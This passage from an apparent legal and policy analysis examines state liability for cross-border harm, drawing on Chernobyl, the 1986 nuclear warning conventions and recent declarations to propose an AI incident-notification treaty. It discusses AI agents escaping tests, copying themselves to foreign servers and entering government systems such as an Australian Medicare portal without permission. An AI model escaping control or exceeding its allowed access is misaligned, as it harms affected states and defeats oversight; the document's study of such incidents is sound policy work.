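If courts extend the environmental rule to software, the easiest claim would be against a government that lets a laboratory train a powerful model without any risk assessment. The forgoing state would need to show a risk of significant harm abroad, but not that harm occurred. The government might answer that a preliminary check had shown no such risk. In its 2015 judgment, the ICJ accepted that Nicaragua could dredge the San Juan without a full assessment because the work posed no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica. The same answer would be hard to defend for a model that had already broken into computers in testing. The court also leaves the content of an assessment largely to domestic law, so a government could comply with a fairly thin one. A likely result is a declaration that the government breached its duty, perhaps with an order to carry out the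 assessment before training continues.

Suppose an agent escapes from a test, copies itself to a rented server abroad and runs there for six hours, causing no loss, before the laboratory deletes it. Like the Medicare intrusion, the escape would be evidence of a risk but not proof of a breach. It would still give the forgoing state a reason to demand the test records. If the records show that the laboratory's government had ignored earlier escapes, the forgoing state could seek a declaration that the lax supervision was wrongful and an order to end it. It could also ask for a guarantee against repetition, though the ICJ usually presumes that a state will not repeat conduct the court has declared wrongful. Compensation would cover at most the cost of finding and removing the agent.

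A forgoing state has most reason to fear a small, continuing chance of catastrophe, but that is also the hardest danger to base a legal claim on. States have lived beside other countries' nuclear reactors for decades, and the ICJ has never held that the remaining risk of an accident is itself unlawful. A state developing AI could probably continue lawfully if it assessed the danger, supervised its laboratories and consulted other states, even if some experts thought the remaining risk intolerable. If it refused to assess the danger or disclose what it knew, the forgoing state would have a much stronger claim. The forgoing state's most realistic request would be for an order like the one Ireland obtained in 2001, requiring the developing state to share information about the risk and cooperate on precautions.

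## Why no state claimed compensation from the Soviet Union after Chernobyl

In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread fallout over much of Europe. The affected countries' governments had better evidence than a forgoing state could expect after most AI accidents. They could measure the fallout, the Soviet state ran the plant, and Soviet experts admitted within months that the plant's staff had broken the rules. Yet no government formally claimed compensation. If they thought they had no legal right to it, a forgoing state has less to rely on than the court rulings suggest. If they only doubted that the Soviet Union would pay, the duty to prevent harm may be sound but hard to enforce.

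### How the rest of Europe found out

The reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April, during a test of one of its turbines, and the Soviet government told nobody abroad. On Monday a worker at a Swedish nuclear power station walked past a radiation detector and set off its alarm, as the American law professor Linda Malone recounted in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1987). The Swedes checked their own plant, then found that monitoring stations across the country were recording unusually high radiation. According to Green Cross' *Tschernobyl Chronik 1986* (2023), a Swedish military research institute suspected a Soviet reactor, and the Soviet atomic energy authority denied it. At nine that evening, nearly three days after the explosion, the Soviet news agency TASS announced an accident with casualties. Foreign experts got a full account only in late August, at a Vienna meeting of the International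 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear power.

Contaminated air reached West Germany on 29 April. Bundesregierung (1986), the West German government's report to parliament on the accident, found that ground-level radiation was twice the natural level in the north and up to ten times that level in the south. On 2 May the government recommended a limit for radioactive iodine in milk. The European Community banned fresh food from Eastern Europe, and at the end of May it set limits for caesium in imported food. In Britain, ministers stopped farmers in several upland areas from selling their lambs, and lifted the last of these restrictions only in 2012.

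George Shultz, the American secretary of state, thought that international law required a state to tell others promptly about an accident like Chernobyl, according to Laka, a Dutch archive on nuclear power. The ICJ's ruling against Albania, which had failed to warn ships about mines in its waters, supported his view. But a state that claimed only for the late warning would probably have recovered little. If the warning had come three days earlier, farmers might have kept their cows indoors and saved some of the milk, but the fallout would still have landed on their fields. Nobody could say how much the delay had added to the loss. That September, governments adopted a treaty on warning each other of future accidents.

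### Who paid

The losses abroad were mostly economic, and West Germany kept the clearest accounts. Its Atomic Energy Act already provided public compensation for damage caused by foreign reactors. By October 1986 the federal authorities had paid 209 million Deutschmarks under that act and another 71 million to vegetable growers under a special scheme. They had also set aside 125 million for other losses, to which the German states added one mark for every two federal marks. The federal total was 405 million Deutschmarks, roughly $200 million at the time. Payments have continued, and *HA 2022 Entwurf Kapitel 1605 Nukleare Sicherheit und Strahlenschutz* (2022), a draft of part of the federal budget, included €330,000 for Chernobyl claims, which now come largely from hunters whose wild boar are too radioactive to sell.

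The British government had paid Welsh farmers more than £8.9 million by 1998 (Brady, 1998, *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*). Sweden compensated the Sami herders whose reindeer had eaten contaminated lichen. Other victims were still asking for help in the summer of 1986. Malone reports that Austrian farmers wanted nearly $5.5 million from their own government for failing to control vegetable sales properly, and that Italian farmers said they were losing $3.3 million a day. Poland lost about $1 million in May alone because of the European Community's import ban. All these costs fell on the victims or on taxpayers in their own countries.

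### Demands and a refusal

Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, demanded compensation within weeks of the accident. *Sowjetunion nennt Kohls Forderung unverschämt* (Küppers, Süddeutsche Zeitung, 1986) reported that Moscow had called the demand impudent and refused to pay. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, responded by recalling what the Soviet people had suffered in the Second World War. Soviet officials also regarded many of the foreign food restrictions as excessive, and suggested to the IAEA that states should be liable for unwarranted restrictions as well as for accidents.

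Other governments were more cautious. Swedish officials studied whether they could sue, but said in May that they probably could not. On 10 July, Britain formally reserved the right to claim compensation for itself and its citizens, but said it would present any claim only after assessing the damage, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British parliament. Michael Jopling, the agriculture minister, also raised British farmers' losses with a visiting Soviet official. Ten years later, Jopling asked the government what approaches it had made. The government replied that ministers had decided it was "unrealistic to expect the Soviet Union to honour such claims" (Hansard, 1996).

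The Austrian government presented no claim either, although some Austrian farmers urged it to sue. One Austrian resident sued the Soviet Union in Austria over injury to health. The law report on that suit, *Radiation Contamination Claim Case* (1991), deals largely with whether Austrian courts could hear it and whether the Soviet embassy and cultural institute in Austria were immune from seizure. An Italian farmer sued for $730 in an Italian court.

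### Why the demands went no further

The British government's official explanation in 1996 was that the Soviet Union had not joined the treaties on nuclear liability. This ruled out the easiest way to get compensation. But a state can also claim under customary law, and Britain had reserved its rights in 1986 even though the Soviet Union was outside those treaties.

The Bundesregierung report gives two other reasons: the Soviet Union refused to recognise any claim, and there was no international tribunal that West Germany could turn to on its own. The second was true, because the Soviet Union had not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction over such disputes. However, governments can present claims without a court, and they settle most of them by negotiation. The lack of a tribunal therefore explains why no state sued, but not why none presented a formal claim.

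Early on, experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* thought that the *Trail Smelter* and *Corfu Channel* cases differed too much from Chernobyl to help much, though they thought the Soviet Union might pay something to improve its image. Fault was still hard to show in May, but it was fairly easy to show by the end of August, because the Soviet delegation in Vienna had explained what went wrong. The staff had planned to run the turbine test at a heat output of at least 700 megawatts but began it at about 200, a level the operating rules prohibited. They had also shut off the emergency cooling and disabled an automatic shutdown. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers put more of the blame on the reactor's design, which would have helped a claimant, since the state had designed the reactor as well as run it. Difficulty in proving fault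 therefore does not explain well why no state claimed compensation after August 1986.

Proving damage was a more serious obstacle. West Germany's radiation protection commission estimated in June 1986 that the accident would add about a year's worth of natural radiation to a resident's lifetime dose. Later measurements suggested even less. The government concluded that there would be no detectable increase in cancer, so it could hardly claim compensation for injury to health. Malone considered damage from radiation hard to prove in general, because an illness it causes may appear years later and can also have many other causes.

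The remaining losses were economic, and many came from precautions. International law allows a victim to recover the cost of reasonable steps to limit damage, so the Soviet objection was not a complete defence. But the West German government admitted in its own report that radiation had been far below the level of acute danger, and that authorities had confused people by using different limits. The federal limit for iodine in milk was 500 becquerels per litre, while the state of Hesse used 20. The Soviet Union could have objected to paying for milk that was banned in Hesse but met the federal limit. Malone added that international law did not ordinarily compensate purely economic loss, and the *Trail Smelter* tribunal had already rejected claims for lost trade.

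Britain had a further reason to hesitate. Malone cites a June 1986 press report in which the agriculture minister said that a claim might set a precedent for Scandinavian countries, which blamed British power stations for acid rain. This is the best direct evidence that a government feared having its own argument used against it. The usual version of this explanation, that governments were protecting their own nuclear industries, has less support. Sweden, Britain and West Germany had reactors, but Austria, Denmark, Norway and Ireland had no nuclear power stations and made no claim either. West Germany, with 21 reactors, even called for a worldwide liability system in which the polluter would pay. But a treaty might have suited it better than an open-ended rule of customary law, because treaties can limit the compensation owed.

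Governments also wanted Soviet help to prevent another accident. The Bundesregierung report observes that closing West Germany's reactors would not have protected it, because about 370 were operating in 26 countries. A state that forgoes AI is likewise still exposed to accidents elsewhere. West Germany therefore worked through the IAEA, where 94 states met in September 1986 to discuss nuclear safety. The Soviet Union soon became more open, and it quickly informed the United States and the IAEA when one of its nuclear submarines had an accident that autumn. Pressing for money would plausibly have put this cooperation at risk, but neither the German nor the British government gave that as its reason for not claiming, so this explanation is an inference.

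The official statements best support a simpler explanation, which is that the Soviet Union had refused to pay and the affected states saw no way to make it pay that was worth the trouble. Uncertainty about the damage made a long dispute even less attractive.

### Bikini and the Rhine

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected, and fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September. Japan also had to destroy large quantities of contaminated tuna. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting a legal duty to pay.

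The United States paid Japan even though no liability treaty covered the test and no court ordered the payment, so victims can get money without either. It had good reasons to pay, since Japan was an important ally whose public was furious, and nobody could seriously dispute what had made the fishermen ill. Two American lawyers, McDougal and Schlei, praised the settlement for compensating the victims without obstructing Western defence, because Japan had not demanded an end to the tests. Malone objects that this put military advantage ahead of the environment. A forgoing state might share her objection, since a payment on these terms would do nothing to make the next test safer.

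On 1 November 1986, six months after Chernobyl, a fire at a warehouse near Basel owned by the Swiss chemical company Sandoz sent large quantities of toxic chemicals into the Rhine. Towns downstream had to close wells and bring in drinking water by tanker. Nolte (1988), in *Völkerrechtliche Praxis der Bundesrepublik Deutschland im Jahre 1986*, records that the West German government also made no claim against Switzerland that year. It accepted a Swiss statement of hope that the parties would settle compensation and the restoration of the river amicably, and said that it would hold Switzerland to this.

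West Germany could have taken Switzerland to the ICJ over Sandoz's pollution of the Rhine, because both countries had ratified a 1957 European convention that allowed either to take a legal dispute there. It could wait because Switzerland was cooperative and Sandoz was rich. The company later settled many of the victims' claims, and the countries along the Rhine agreed to draw up a plan for cleaning up the river by 2000. The states thus avoided deciding whether Switzerland had broken international law. Governments may decide against making a claim because they expect to be paid anyway, as well as because they expect to get nothing.

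### What the silence proves

Custom depends on state practice, so the absence of claims can be evidence against a customary rule, but it is much weaker evidence if states had other reasons for not claiming. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor considered an argument that states had rarely prosecuted foreign sailors for collisions on the high seas. It replied that this would show a custom only if states had abstained because they believed they had a duty to. By the same reasoning, the absence of claims after Chernobyl would show that the Soviet Union owed nothing only if the other governments had believed so.

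The affected states' behaviour suggests that they were not sure they lacked a right to compensation. Kohl demanded payment, and Britain reserved its right to claim, which it would have had no reason to do if it was sure it had no such right. The British government told parliament in 1989 that its position had not changed (Hansard, 1989). Malone thought the Soviet Union was "certainly responsible" under international law, although she considered enforcement virtually impossible. In the following decade the ICJ confirmed that the no-harm principle is part of international law. The lack of claims is therefore weak evidence against a duty to take care.

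The absence of claims is much stronger evidence against strict liability. A nuclear reactor is the standard example of an ultra-hazardous activity, and everyone knew where the fallout had come from. If governments had believed that customary international law already imposed strict liability, they could have said so in May 1986 without waiting to learn who had made a mistake. The closest West Germany came to saying so was a written answer, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, that the foreign party causing the damage bears the liability. But the question concerned insurers' reserves under German law, so the answer is little evidence of what the Soviet Union owed as a state. Malone, writing soon after the accident, called strict liability the most tenuous of the theories available to a claimant.

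Because no state pursued a claim, no tribunal decided whether the cost of food restrictions was recoverable or how much care the Soviet Union had owed. A government facing a similar accident today would have to argue both points from the beginning. A state can also lose a claim by behaving for long enough as if it had dropped it. A formal reservation, like Britain's in July 1986, takes almost no effort and makes it harder to argue that the state has dropped its claim.

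### After an AI accident

A forgoing state would face several of the same obstacles. No treaty makes states or companies liable for cross-border harm from AI in general, and neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. Either could refuse to pay, as the Soviet Union did, and most forgoing states would have little power to make it pay.

The source of an AI accident might be harder to identify than the source of the Chernobyl fallout. Swedish instruments detected the fallout without any help from Moscow, and the wind direction pointed to its origin. An AI agent may leave traces on the computers it enters, but these may not reveal which laboratory trained it. Australia learned who was behind the Medicare intrusion because OpenAI told it. A state claiming compensation would usually also have to show that another government had failed to supervise a private company,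 whereas the Soviet Union ran the Chernobyl plant itself.

The argument over precautions would almost certainly recur after an AI accident. Suppose an agent disables one hospital and the health ministry disconnects every other hospital in the country from outside networks for a week. Most of the loss would come from the ministry's decision. The developing state could call it an overreaction, particularly if neighbouring countries had done nothing. Officials would have to decide within hours, before anyone knew how far the agent had spread, and the case for acting early would look weaker once the danger had passed. A forgoing state could reduce such disputes by agreeing beforehand which precautions are reasonable and who pays for them.

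A state that forgoes frontier AI development has no frontier laboratories to protect, so it should have less reason to fear setting a precedent. Austria's example suggests that this may not be enough to make it claim compensation. Britain's worry about acid rain also shows that a state may fear a precedent being used against a different industry, and a state without AI laboratories may still have chemical plants or coal-fired power stations near a border.

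The wish for cooperation would probably restrain a forgoing state more than it restrained West Germany, which wanted information and safer reactors from the Soviet Union but did not need its electricity. A forgoing state might run its hospitals and tax offices on models from the country it was accusing, and would need that country's laboratories to help find and stop the agent. It might reasonably prefer a quick payment from the company, as many victims of the Sandoz spill did. The company would be more likely than its government to agree to pay, since it could treat the payment as a business expense and would set no precedent between states. But payment would depend on the company having enough money and wanting to keep its customers, and would not oblige the developing state to supervise its laboratories better.

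## Warning and helping other states after an accident

A state that cannot count on compensation can still limit its losses if it hears of an accident early and gets expert help. The Soviet Union kept silent about Chernobyl for nearly three days. Within five months of the accident, governments adopted one treaty on warning other states and another on helping them. Neither treaty settles who pays for the damage, which probably made agreement easier. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that three states accepted the warning treaty on the day it opened for signature, so it entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counted 133 parties, including four international organisations.

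### What the 1986 conventions require

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 2019) requires a state to warn others of an accident that releases radioactive material or is likely to. The duty applies if the release has crossed or could cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The activities covered include fuel plants, waste stores, shipments and any reactor "wherever located", including a submarine's. Nuclear weapons are not covered, though a state may choose to report an accident involving one.

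The convention applies to private operators as well as public ones, because it covers companies under a state's jurisdiction or control. A state therefore has to warn others about an accident at a private power station even if nobody has proved that the company acted for the state. An AI treaty could avoid the argument over attribution in the same way.

The convention doesn't specify the level of radiation at which the duty begins or who decides whether a release is significant. In practice, the state where the accident happened decides, because it usually knows first and holds the evidence.

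Once the duty applies, that state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every state that the release affects or may affect. Its first message gives the nature, time and place of the accident. It must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. It need only send the data it has at the time, so it cannot use an unfinished investigation as an excuse for delay. It must also send updates as the emergency develops. The IAEA passes the warning on to its other members. Each party must name a contact point that is available at all hours.

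A state can send details in confidence, which limits what the recipients may do with them. But the convention, unlike the ILC's articles on prevention, gives the state no general right to withhold information for national security reasons.

A state that stays silent about an accident breaks the treaty, but it faces no fine or inspection. If talks don't settle the dispute within a year, another party can take it to arbitration or the ICJ, unless either state opted out of those procedures when it joined. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all opted out.

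The companion treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 2019), lets any party ask any other for help, wherever the accident began. The state that receives the request must answer promptly but may refuse. States are supposed to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. The state that asked for help directs the work on its own territory, and both sides must protect confidential information.

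The state that asks for help also pays for it, unless the helper offers it free. When deciding whether to charge, the helper must consider where the accident began and the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities. Even so, a state whose reactor exploded could in principle charge its neighbour for advice on the fallout. The neighbour must also give the visiting experts immunity for their work, and cannot sue them or their government over damage they cause while helping, except for wilful misconduct. It can still bring any claim it has over the accident itself. States can also opt out of many of these protections.

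### A cloud that no state acknowledged

The notification convention failed in 2017. In late September and early October, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in reactor fuel. They found almost nothing else, which made a reactor accident very unlikely and pointed to a plant that processes spent fuel or makes radiation sources. The IAEA asked its members what they had measured and whether they knew of a cause. More than forty sent data, and none reported an accident.

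French and German experts traced the winds back towards the southern Urals, where the Mayak plant reprocesses spent fuel. In November Russia's weather service said a station near Mayak had recorded almost a thousand times the previous month's level. Rosatom, the state company that owns the plant, denied that anything had gone wrong there, and a Russian commission suggested that a satellite might have burned up in the atmosphere. In 2019 Olivier Masson, a French radiation scientist, and dozens of colleagues analysed more than a thousand air measurements and concluded that Mayak was the most likely source. No state has acknowledged the release.

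It is uncertain whether anyone broke the convention. The concentrations that reached most of Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could have admitted the accident and still denied that it was significant for another state's safety. France's radiation safety institute estimated that a release of that size in France would have required measures to protect people within a few kilometres of the site. An accident can therefore be serious in the country where it happens without triggering the duty to warn other states. The convention also gave the IAEA no power to visit Mayak uninvited, and Russia had inherited the Soviet opt-out from compulsory settlement of disputes.

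In 2017, as after Chernobyl, the other governments could at least detect the release themselves and estimate its source from the wind. A forgoing state would often lack such evidence of an AI accident, so it would depend on the developing state's honesty even more than Europe did then.

### The Medicare delays against the nuclear model

In the Medicare case, the Australian prime minister's office heard of the intrusion 93 days after it happened. The table divides this period into separate delays and shows which duty would have shortened each one.

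| Period in 2026 | Cause of the delay | Missing duty |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August (54 days) | OpenAI had not noticed the intrusion | To monitor tests and review their logs; the 1986 conventions contain no such duty |
| 11 August to 10 September (30 days) | OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia | For OpenAI to tell the American government, and for that government to warn Australia |
| 10 to 11 September (1 day) | OpenAI wrote to a public address for reporting security flaws | To keep a contact point open at all hours |
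| 11 to 15 September (4 days) | Services Australia took time to confirm the flaw and alert the Signals Directorate | None between states |
| 15 to 19 September (4 days) | Officials had not told the prime minister's office | None between states |

A treaty copied from the nuclear one could have shortened this delay by about a month, but it might have made no difference. Australian officials rated the impact as "low", so the American government might have decided that the intrusion was not significant enough to report. The month mattered because the portal stayed online throughout with a flaw that OpenAI knew about and Services Australia did not.

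OpenAI has said that it learned of the Hugging Face break-in only after the victim had announced it, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). A system that only carries warnings from the developer to the victim would have been useless in that case. The system also has to let a victim ask who is missing an agent, as the IAEA asked about ruthenium in 2017, and it has to make the answers more reliable than they were then.

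### What governments have promised since

The idea that AI developers should report incidents is older than these cases. In 2023, the G7 countries agreed on voluntary principles, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, under which developers should "work towards" reporting incidents to one another and to governments, among others. The principles include no request for governments to warn one another.

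On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which had 22 signatories that day from 20 countries and the European Commission. It asks governments to develop common standards and more transparency, including "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared this institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Albanese was among the signatories, and his office had heard about the Medicare intrusion two days before the call was issued.

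The Call creates no obligation. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that it sets up no agency and that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories. The signatories were therefore mostly states that would receive warnings about frontier AI, and did not include the United States and China, which would have the most to report.

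Two days later the heads of the laboratories asked for something similar at the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face went furthest, suggesting that companies be required to share the full record of what an agent did. The American government was more guarded. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

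That objection need not rule out a duty to warn, since the 1986 convention imposes one without regulating how states run their reactors. The United States has accepted a narrow version with China. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the American government had announced a channel for AI incidents after a summit between Trump and Xi. No public text seems to define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one, so it is hard to call the channel a legal duty. A firmer precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. But a channel between two developing states does not help a forgoing state unless one of them passes the warning on.

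Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, comes closer. In it, policy-makers, researchers and developers say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the details are much weaker. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents, losses of control and warning signs of serious harm, and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help. The developers make a firmer promise, to put in place means of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

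It is unclear which governments signed the declaration, and its published copies differ in wording. Governments would not tolerate either problem in a treaty. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's copy, posted a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* also counts six signatories, but names those three among the countries whose leaders joined the video call. The three may have signed late, since the declaration was open to new endorsements, or the Dutch list may mix participants with signatories. The Dutch copy and the French original, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the urgent priorities, but the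 Canadian copy omits it.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the international declaration on AI safety and security. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, although Al Bayan reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part in the talks. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The criticism is fair on incident reporting, because OpenAI could have waited a month to tell Australia and still have complied with the text.

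The latest initiative came on 23 November at a summit in Bridgetown that the UN held jointly with Barbados. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for an international framework with independent oversight, and for states to share lessons from serious incidents (WAM, 2026). He wanted the framework within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), but he can only propose it and cannot bind anyone to it. Sharing lessons is also much slower than warning a country whose systems an agent has just entered. In a speech that the United Nations transcribed, Costa Rica suggested a modest start with shared terms and compatible incident reports before a UN dialogue on AI in 2027.

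### A notification convention for AI

None of these texts obliges one state to warn another about an AI accident. A treaty that did so could borrow most of its machinery from 1986, but it would need a different trigger. "Significance for another state" left too much to the judgement of the state with something to hide. A list of events would leave less. States could agree to report whenever an AI system developed or run under their jurisdiction

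- enters a government system, or one that runs an essential service, in another country without permission;
- escapes its developer's control and may be running on computers abroad;
- causes death, serious injury or a lengthy interruption of an essential service in another country, or comes close to doing so.

The Medicare intrusion meets the first test even if it did little damage. The drawback of a low threshold is that officials who receive hundreds of trivial reports will stop reading them. OpenAI alone has notified dozens of third parties. The treaty could therefore have states report minor intrusions only to the state concerned, on a short standard form, and issue general alerts only for AI agents that have not been contained and accidents that threaten lives.

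The drafters could copy their deadlines from European cybersecurity law. According to HSF Kramer, it requires important companies to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Companies therefore can't wait until they finish investigating to give the first warning. An AI treaty might give the laboratory 24 hours to tell its own government and the victim, and that government another 24 hours to warn the victim's government. On that timetable, the Australian government would have heard by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did.

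A treaty between states cannot bind OpenAI directly, so each party would have to pass a law that makes its laboratories report and punishes those that do not. The reporting laws of the EU, California and New York already do much of this, but the treaty would have to add a duty for the authorities to forward the reports to the affected state. A breach of the treaty would also be much easier to prove than a breach of the general duty of care, because Australia would need only the times at which the American government received the report and forwarded it.

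Each state would name a contact point, as in 1986, staffed at all hours. The office that responds to national cyber emergencies is the natural choice in most countries, and the Paris declaration favours building on such arrangements. Regular test messages would show whether anyone answers. The treaty should also say how quickly the contact point must alert the agency that runs the affected system and the officials above it, because Australia lost eight days after Services Australia read the email.

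An institution has to keep the list of contacts and pass on general alerts, as the IAEA does for reactors. Until states create one, they could give the job to an existing body, though without technical staff it could do little more than forward messages. The institution should also be able to circulate a victim's question about an unidentified agent. Every state developing AI would then have to ask its laboratories to search their logs and reply by a set date, and a named official would be responsible for the reply. A government could still lie, as some government may have done in 2017, but a false written answer would be a separate breach of the treaty, and a whistleblower or a later leak could expose it.

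### Help from those who know the model

Hugging Face's experience shows what kind of help a victim may need. Its staff wanted to use an AI model to analyse the intruder's commands, but according to HSF Kramer the leading commercial services refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used an openly available model on its own servers, which also avoided sending stolen passwords to other companies. A forgoing state might not have the hardware or staff to do that during an emergency. Under an assistance treaty, the developing state could have laboratories ready to provide a suitable model, engineers who know how the escaped agent behaves, and the agent's logs.

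The nuclear rule on payment would suit such a treaty badly, because it is meant for cases such as a distant country sending doctors to a disaster it had no part in. If the helping state's own laboratory lost control of the agent, that state should pay, whether or not it had been careless. It also could not be free to refuse help, because it may be the only one that has the logs or can switch the agent off. Immunity for visiting engineers is easier to accept, if it covers only their rescue work and not their part in the original test.

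### Secrets and blind spots

Laboratories and security agencies will object that a report can do damage. To warn Australia, OpenAI had to describe a working method of breaking into a government server, and anyone who read the email before the portal went offline could have used it. The problem is worse when the flaw is in software that many countries use. China has required companies since 2021 to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, and Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the state might be stockpiling these flaws for attacks. American officials would not want a treaty that made them send similar information to Beijing.

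To protect itself, a victim needs to know which system the agent entered, when, what it took or changed, and whether it is still active. It needs the technical details of the flaw the agent exploited only if it has to repair the system itself. When the flaw is in a commercial product, the laboratory can tell the manufacturer first and release the details once a repair is ready, as OpenAI says it did with the flaw its agents used to escape in July. No report needs to include the model's weights or training methods. Guidelines on nuclear assistance, available on Dipublico, an online library of international law, protect commercial and diplomatic secrets but still allow regulators to use them appropriately. An AI treaty could adopt the same compromise.

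Warnings about military and intelligence models would be harder to secure, because states would probably insist on deciding for themselves whether to report accidents, as they did for nuclear weapons. A forgoing state could ask for at least an anonymous warning that an agent was loose in its networks, without the name of the programme it came from, but it could not easily check whether other states were giving such warnings.

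The stronger objection is that a state cannot report what its laboratories have not noticed. In the Medicare case, 54 of the 93 days passed before the laboratory noticed. If the duty to report begins only when a laboratory knows of an accident, laboratories may have a reason not to look. The treaty would therefore have to require states to make laboratories keep complete logs of tests in which agents can reach outside systems, and review them within a fixed time. If OpenAI had reviewed the June test within a week and then met the two 24-hour deadlines, Australia would have heard by about 27 June. Automated alarms could shorten this further, though nobody outside the laboratories has shown how many escapes the alarms miss. The confidential channels for whistleblowers that the Paris signatories promised would help when staff have noticed an escape but managers keep quiet.

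The notification convention also helps parties that have no nuclear activities of their own. If such a party borders a nuclear state outside the convention, it can ask the IAEA to study and help set up a suitable system for monitoring radiation. The drafters expected that some neighbours would never send a warning. For AI, the equivalent would be money and expertise to help forgoing states detect agents on their own government and hospital networks. Agents can reach any country over the internet, so the right to ask for that help should not depend on sharing a border.

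## Why states avoid liability for harm done by private companies

The 1986 conventions on warning and assistance do not settle who pays for the damage from an accident. Governments discussed that question in the ILC from 1978 to 2006 and ended with a non-binding text under which the company should pay first. Space flight is the only field in which states have agreed to pay for accidents themselves without proof of fault.

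### Twenty-eight years in the ILC

When the ILC took up harm from lawful activities in 1978, Quentin-Baxter started from the view that "an innocent victim should not be left to bear loss or injury", according to the commentary to the *Draft principles on the allocation of loss*. Barbosa, who succeeded him in 1985, wanted the state to pay. According to Pemmaraju, this was partly because states had not agreed on any way to make individuals pay directly.

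Governments' best-known objection, that a state should not pay for harm from activities it may lawfully allow, is weaker than it sounds. Many national laws make a company pay for an explosion even if it had a permit and took every precaution. The company pays because it ran the risk, and paying does not imply wrongdoing. An ILC working group used similar reasoning in a draft available from the United Nations, under which an activity could remain lawful and still create a duty to compensate. Some governments were not convinced. In United Nations (1995), a record of a debate in the General Assembly's legal committee, Slovakia's delegate doubted the whole project because the ILC seemed to be creating a new legal category.

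A better objection was that the state would be paying other people's debts. In a UN meeting record, one speaker in the ILC distinguished between making operators pay and making a state pay for operators who had no money or could not be found. A government collects some tax from a chemical plant, but an accident could cost more than the plant ever earned. But somebody has to bear the loss, and the victims' government had even less to do with the plant than the host government, which could have refused the permit or insisted on insurance. The victims have the better case on fairness, but it did not persuade enough governments.

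By 1997 some governments wanted to abandon the work on liability. Pemmaraju names Britain, Japan and the Czech Republic, but says a majority, including China, Italy and Brazil, wanted to finish it. After finishing its articles on prevention, the ILC returned to compensation and kept Barbosa's later proposal to make the operator liable.

Under the International Law Commission's 2006 principles, a state should ensure that foreign victims of a hazardous activity on its territory receive "prompt and adequate compensation". The state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, the state should ensure that more is available, but it need not pay itself. According to the commentary, compensation can be adequate even if it is less than the actual loss, as long as it is not arbitrary or grossly disproportionate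 to the damage.

The ILC thought it unjust to make victims prove negligence when the technology is complex and the industry keeps its risks secret. That reasoning fits AI laboratories well. But victims would still have to prove that the technology caused their loss, and they might recover less if they had contributed to that loss.

A 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining shows how this approach can leave damage uncompensated. Under the law of the sea, a private company needs a state to sponsor it before it may mine the international seabed. The seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal held that a sponsoring state is not liable for the company's damage if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures to make the company comply. Pemmaraju notes that the state does not have to make up the difference if the company cannot pay. The chamber suggested a trust fund to cover the uncompensated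 damage.

The ILC asked the General Assembly to endorse the 2006 principles and urge states to act on them, but the Assembly only took note of them and commended them to governments' attention (United Nations General Assembly, *A/RES/61/36*, 2006). Sixteen years later the subject was still on the Assembly's agenda (United Nations General Assembly, *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities*, 2022). The ILC has since taken up compensation again, and one of its members, Oyarzabal (2026), commented on the first report in July. But that project concerns wrongful acts, so it will not help a victim if the neighbouring state took proper care.

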